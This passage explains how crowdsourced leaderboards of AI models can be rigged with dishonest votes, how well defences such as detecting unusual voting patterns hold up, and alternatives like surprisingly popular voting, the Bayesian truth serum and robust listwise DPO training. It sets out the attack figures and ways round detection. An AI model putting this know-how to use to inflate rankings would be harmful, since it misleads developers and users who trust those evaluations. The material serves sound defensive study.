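| Huang and colleagues | 381 | 129th to 125th place |
| Min and colleagues | 20,000 | Up about 10 places on average |
| Fleisig and colleagues | Under 2,000 | Up 2 or 3 places, for many models |
| Fleisig and colleagues | Up to 10,000 | Up as many as 20 places |

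The first three rows count only votes in contests that included the chosen model. The site picks the contestants, so an attacker would need about 206,000 prompts to get those 3,127 votes. Min and colleagues found that votes on other contests help too, as with the lie about B and C. With their 20,000 votes, the chosen model gained only about four places when the attacker influenced just that model's contests. When the attacker used every contest, a model could gain five or six places without appearing in any of the new contests.

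These figures assume an attacker who can usually tell which anonymous models wrote the answers. In Min and colleagues' simulation, the gain fell from about ten places to between four and six when the attacker couldn't identify the models in half the contests. Adding 100,000 honest votes reduced the gain by about one place. According to Fleisig and colleagues, the number of dishonest votes needed to move a leaderboard grows in proportion to its size. By that rule, a board with five million votes would need about 50 times as many dishonest votes as the one they studied.

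Some distortions don't require dishonest votes. Fleisig and colleagues raised models by up to 15 places by adding honest votes on prompts that suited those models, such as prompts in one language. Adding ten copies of another model also raised some models by up to 15 places, for the same reason that copying the cloud joke could change which other joke won. Combining the two methods raised one model by 45 places, although only nine of the 55 models gained more than ten places.

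The defences gave partial protection:

- *Suspending users who repeat the same vote.* This removed 80% of the gain from one simple strategy in Min and colleagues' test, but an attacker can easily vary the votes.
- *Flagging users with unusual voting patterns.* This caught the cruder attacks. An adapted attack reduced the detection rate to 20% and kept more than 85% of its gain.
- *Discarding votes that contradict past results.* At the strictest setting, attackers still gained six or seven places. This setting discards every upset by a model with less than a 30% chance of winning, so it also removes honest evidence that a model is underrated.
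- *Giving more weight to wins by high-ranked models.* Fleisig and colleagues found that this reduced the largest gain from added copies from 15 places to eight, but the average gain rose slightly, from 2.74 to 2.81.

The last defence adapts Nauru's version of the Borda count, which gives one point for first place, half a point for second and a third of a point for third. In the example with two raters, burying B lowers its score by a sixth of a point instead of a whole point. A still wins, but if both raters bury their rivals, C finishes behind A and B instead of tying with them.

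Huang and colleagues worked with Chatbot Arena on other measures, including logins, limits on votes per account and tests to block bots. They estimated that an attack would cost about $440 without defences. These measures multiply that cost by forcing an attacker to maintain many accounts. They don't expect any defence to stop someone who can pay many real people to vote. At the time, Chatbot Arena knew of no attempts to manipulate its rankings.

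### Asking people to predict the vote

A developer can also ask each rater for both a vote and a prediction of how others will vote, as Dražen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy proposed in 2017. The winner is the *surprisingly popular* answer, whose share of the votes most exceeds the share people predicted.

In *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!*, Hosseini, Shah and colleagues (2021) explain the idea with the question "Is Philadelphia the capital of Pennsylvania?" The capital is Harrisburg, but most people say yes. Suppose 60% say yes and predict that 90% of people will agree. The 40% who say no know that the mistake is common, so they predict that 60% will say yes. The average prediction for "yes" is 78%, above its actual 60%. "No" gets 40% of the votes, more than the predicted 22%, so the correct answer wins.

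The proof that the method works assumes that people start with the same beliefs about the question, understand how opinions depend on the truth, and differ only in the private evidence they have seen. It also assumes that people who vote for an answer think it more likely to be true than other people do. Under these conditions, the method finds the right answer as the crowd becomes very large, even if most people are wrong.

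Hosseini and colleagues tested a version for rankings with 720 online participants and 60 questions. Each question asked about the populations of four countries, the box-office earnings of four films or the auction prices of four paintings. Participants gave either their top choice or a full ranking, and the predictions took the same two forms. Four items have 24 possible rankings, too many for people to assign a probability to each, so the method decides the order of each pair separately.

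The individual votes and predictions were hardly better than guessing. Combining them gave significantly fewer errors, both in finding the top item and in recovering the whole order. When the votes and predictions were both full rankings, the method beat six standard voting rules, including Borda and Copeland, even though those rules were given three times as many votes. Asking people for their top choice and a predicted ranking also worked better than asking for a full ranking and a predicted top choice. The average errors cover all 60 questions, apparently including 15 that the researchers used to tune the method, so they may be slightly too low.

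This success depends on the question having a correct answer. Suppose 60% of people prefer the umbrella joke to the cloud joke, but on average people predict that 78% will. The cloud joke is surprisingly popular, with 40% support against a predicted 22%, but only because people underestimated how many others prefer it. That doesn't make it funnier, and choosing it would overrule an honest majority.

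The method could help more when raters judge whether an answer is correct. If a persuasive wrong answer fools most raters, the few who spot the error may also predict that others will miss it. But the method doesn't stop raters from lying. Someone who wants the cloud joke to win can vote for it and predict that nobody else will, which makes its share of the vote look more surprising.

### Paying for honest opinions

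Prelec's *Bayesian truth serum*, from 2004, also asks for a vote and a prediction, but uses them to decide how much to pay each person. It doesn't need a correct answer, so it can apply to jokes. The payment for a vote depends on

ln(the answer's actual share of votes / the geometric average of people's predictions for it).

Raters are paid well for a vote if the answer they chose turns out to be more common than people predicted. They are also paid separately for accurate predictions, which are scored logarithmically.

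Raters can expect a higher score from voting honestly because they treat their own taste as evidence about everyone else's. Suppose everyone thinks it equally likely that 80% or 40% of the public prefer the umbrella joke to the cloud joke. An umbrella fan takes her own preference as evidence for the higher figure, so she expects 67% to agree with her. A cloud fan expects only 50% to prefer the umbrella joke. If everyone else votes honestly, the umbrella fan's expected score is 0.05 for an honest vote and −0.28 for a dishonest one. For the cloud fan, the figures are 0.11 and −0.19.

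The guarantee rests on several assumptions:

- There are many respondents, so one person's answers barely affect the totals.
- Everyone starts with the same beliefs about the population and updates them correctly in light of their own opinion.
- People with the same opinion make the same predictions, and people with different opinions make different ones.
- Each person wants to maximise the expected payment and doesn't care who wins.
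- Everyone else answers honestly.

The fourth assumption fails for the voters most likely to lie. A few cents won't change the votes of an AI company that wants its model at the top of a leaderboard. The payments are better suited to hired raters, who might otherwise click at random or guess what the developer wants to hear. But asking for predictions takes more of the raters' time. Kleine Buening and colleagues consider payment schemes often impractical, so their own method avoids them.

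### Training for the worst-case ranking

Developers can also train in a way that relies less on each ranking being right. Wu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization*, modify the Plackett-Luce form of DPO for this purpose. They imagine an opponent who can move up to a fraction ρ of the probability from the observed ranking to any other rankings of the same answers. Training then minimises the loss under the opponent's most damaging choice:

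robust loss = (1 − ρ) × loss on the observed ranking + ρ × loss on the worst ranking.

The least probable ranking always lists the answers from the lowest score to the highest, so it can be found with a single sort, even among the 362,880 possible rankings of nine answers. The numerators in the Plackett-Luce formula multiply to the same number for every ranking, since each answer's worth appears once. Only the denominators change, and each is the total worth of the answers still available. Picking the lowest-scoring answers first keeps each total as large as possible, which makes the probability as small as possible.

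For jokes A, B and C with worths of 4, 2 and 1, the worst ranking is C, B, A, which has a probability of 1/21 and a loss of 3.045. If the rater reported A, B, C, the ordinary loss is 0.965. With ρ at 0.05, the robust loss is 0.95 × 0.965 + 0.05 × 3.045 = 1.069.

The extra term discourages large gaps between scores. With a single verdict for A over B, the best-fitting gap is infinite under the ordinary loss. With ρ at 0.05, it is 2.94, which implies a 95% probability that A beats B.

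Wu and colleagues tested this by deliberately corrupting some of the training rankings in UltraFeedback, each of which orders four answers. The table shows how well the trained models' orderings matched clean rankings, measured by Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. The robust results use ρ = 0.05.

| Training rankings | 0.6B model, ordinary | 0.6B model, robust | 8B model, ordinary | 8B model, robust |
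|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.288 | 0.276 | 0.362 | 0.347 |
| Closest pair swapped in all | 0.244 | 0.262 | 0.322 | 0.327 |
| Worse answer moved to first place in 40% | 0.243 | 0.251 | 0.321 | 0.329 |
| Worse answer moved to first place in all | 0.119 | 0.154 | 0.103 | 0.146 |

Robust training was slightly less accurate than ordinary training on clean rankings and slightly more accurate on corrupted ones, with the clearest gains when every ranking had the wrong answer on top. Doubling ρ to 0.10 made robust training worse than ordinary training in nearly every case. The developer therefore has to choose ρ well without knowing how many of the rankings are wrong.

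In a second test, the policy wrote its own answers and a reward model ranked them four at a time. GPT-4 preferred the smaller trained model's answers to the data set's preferred answers 5.9% of the time after ordinary training and 10.5% with ρ at 0.02. For the larger model, the rate was 23.8% after ordinary training, 24.2% with ρ at 0.02 and 28.9% with ρ at 0.05.

The corrupted rankings in these tests were errors, not attempts to make a particular answer win. A coordinated campaign would be harder to counter because its false rankings would all favor the same answer. If 60% of people prefer the forecast joke but dishonest votes reduce its apparent share to 40%, robust training narrows the gap between the two scores but still puts the cloud joke first.
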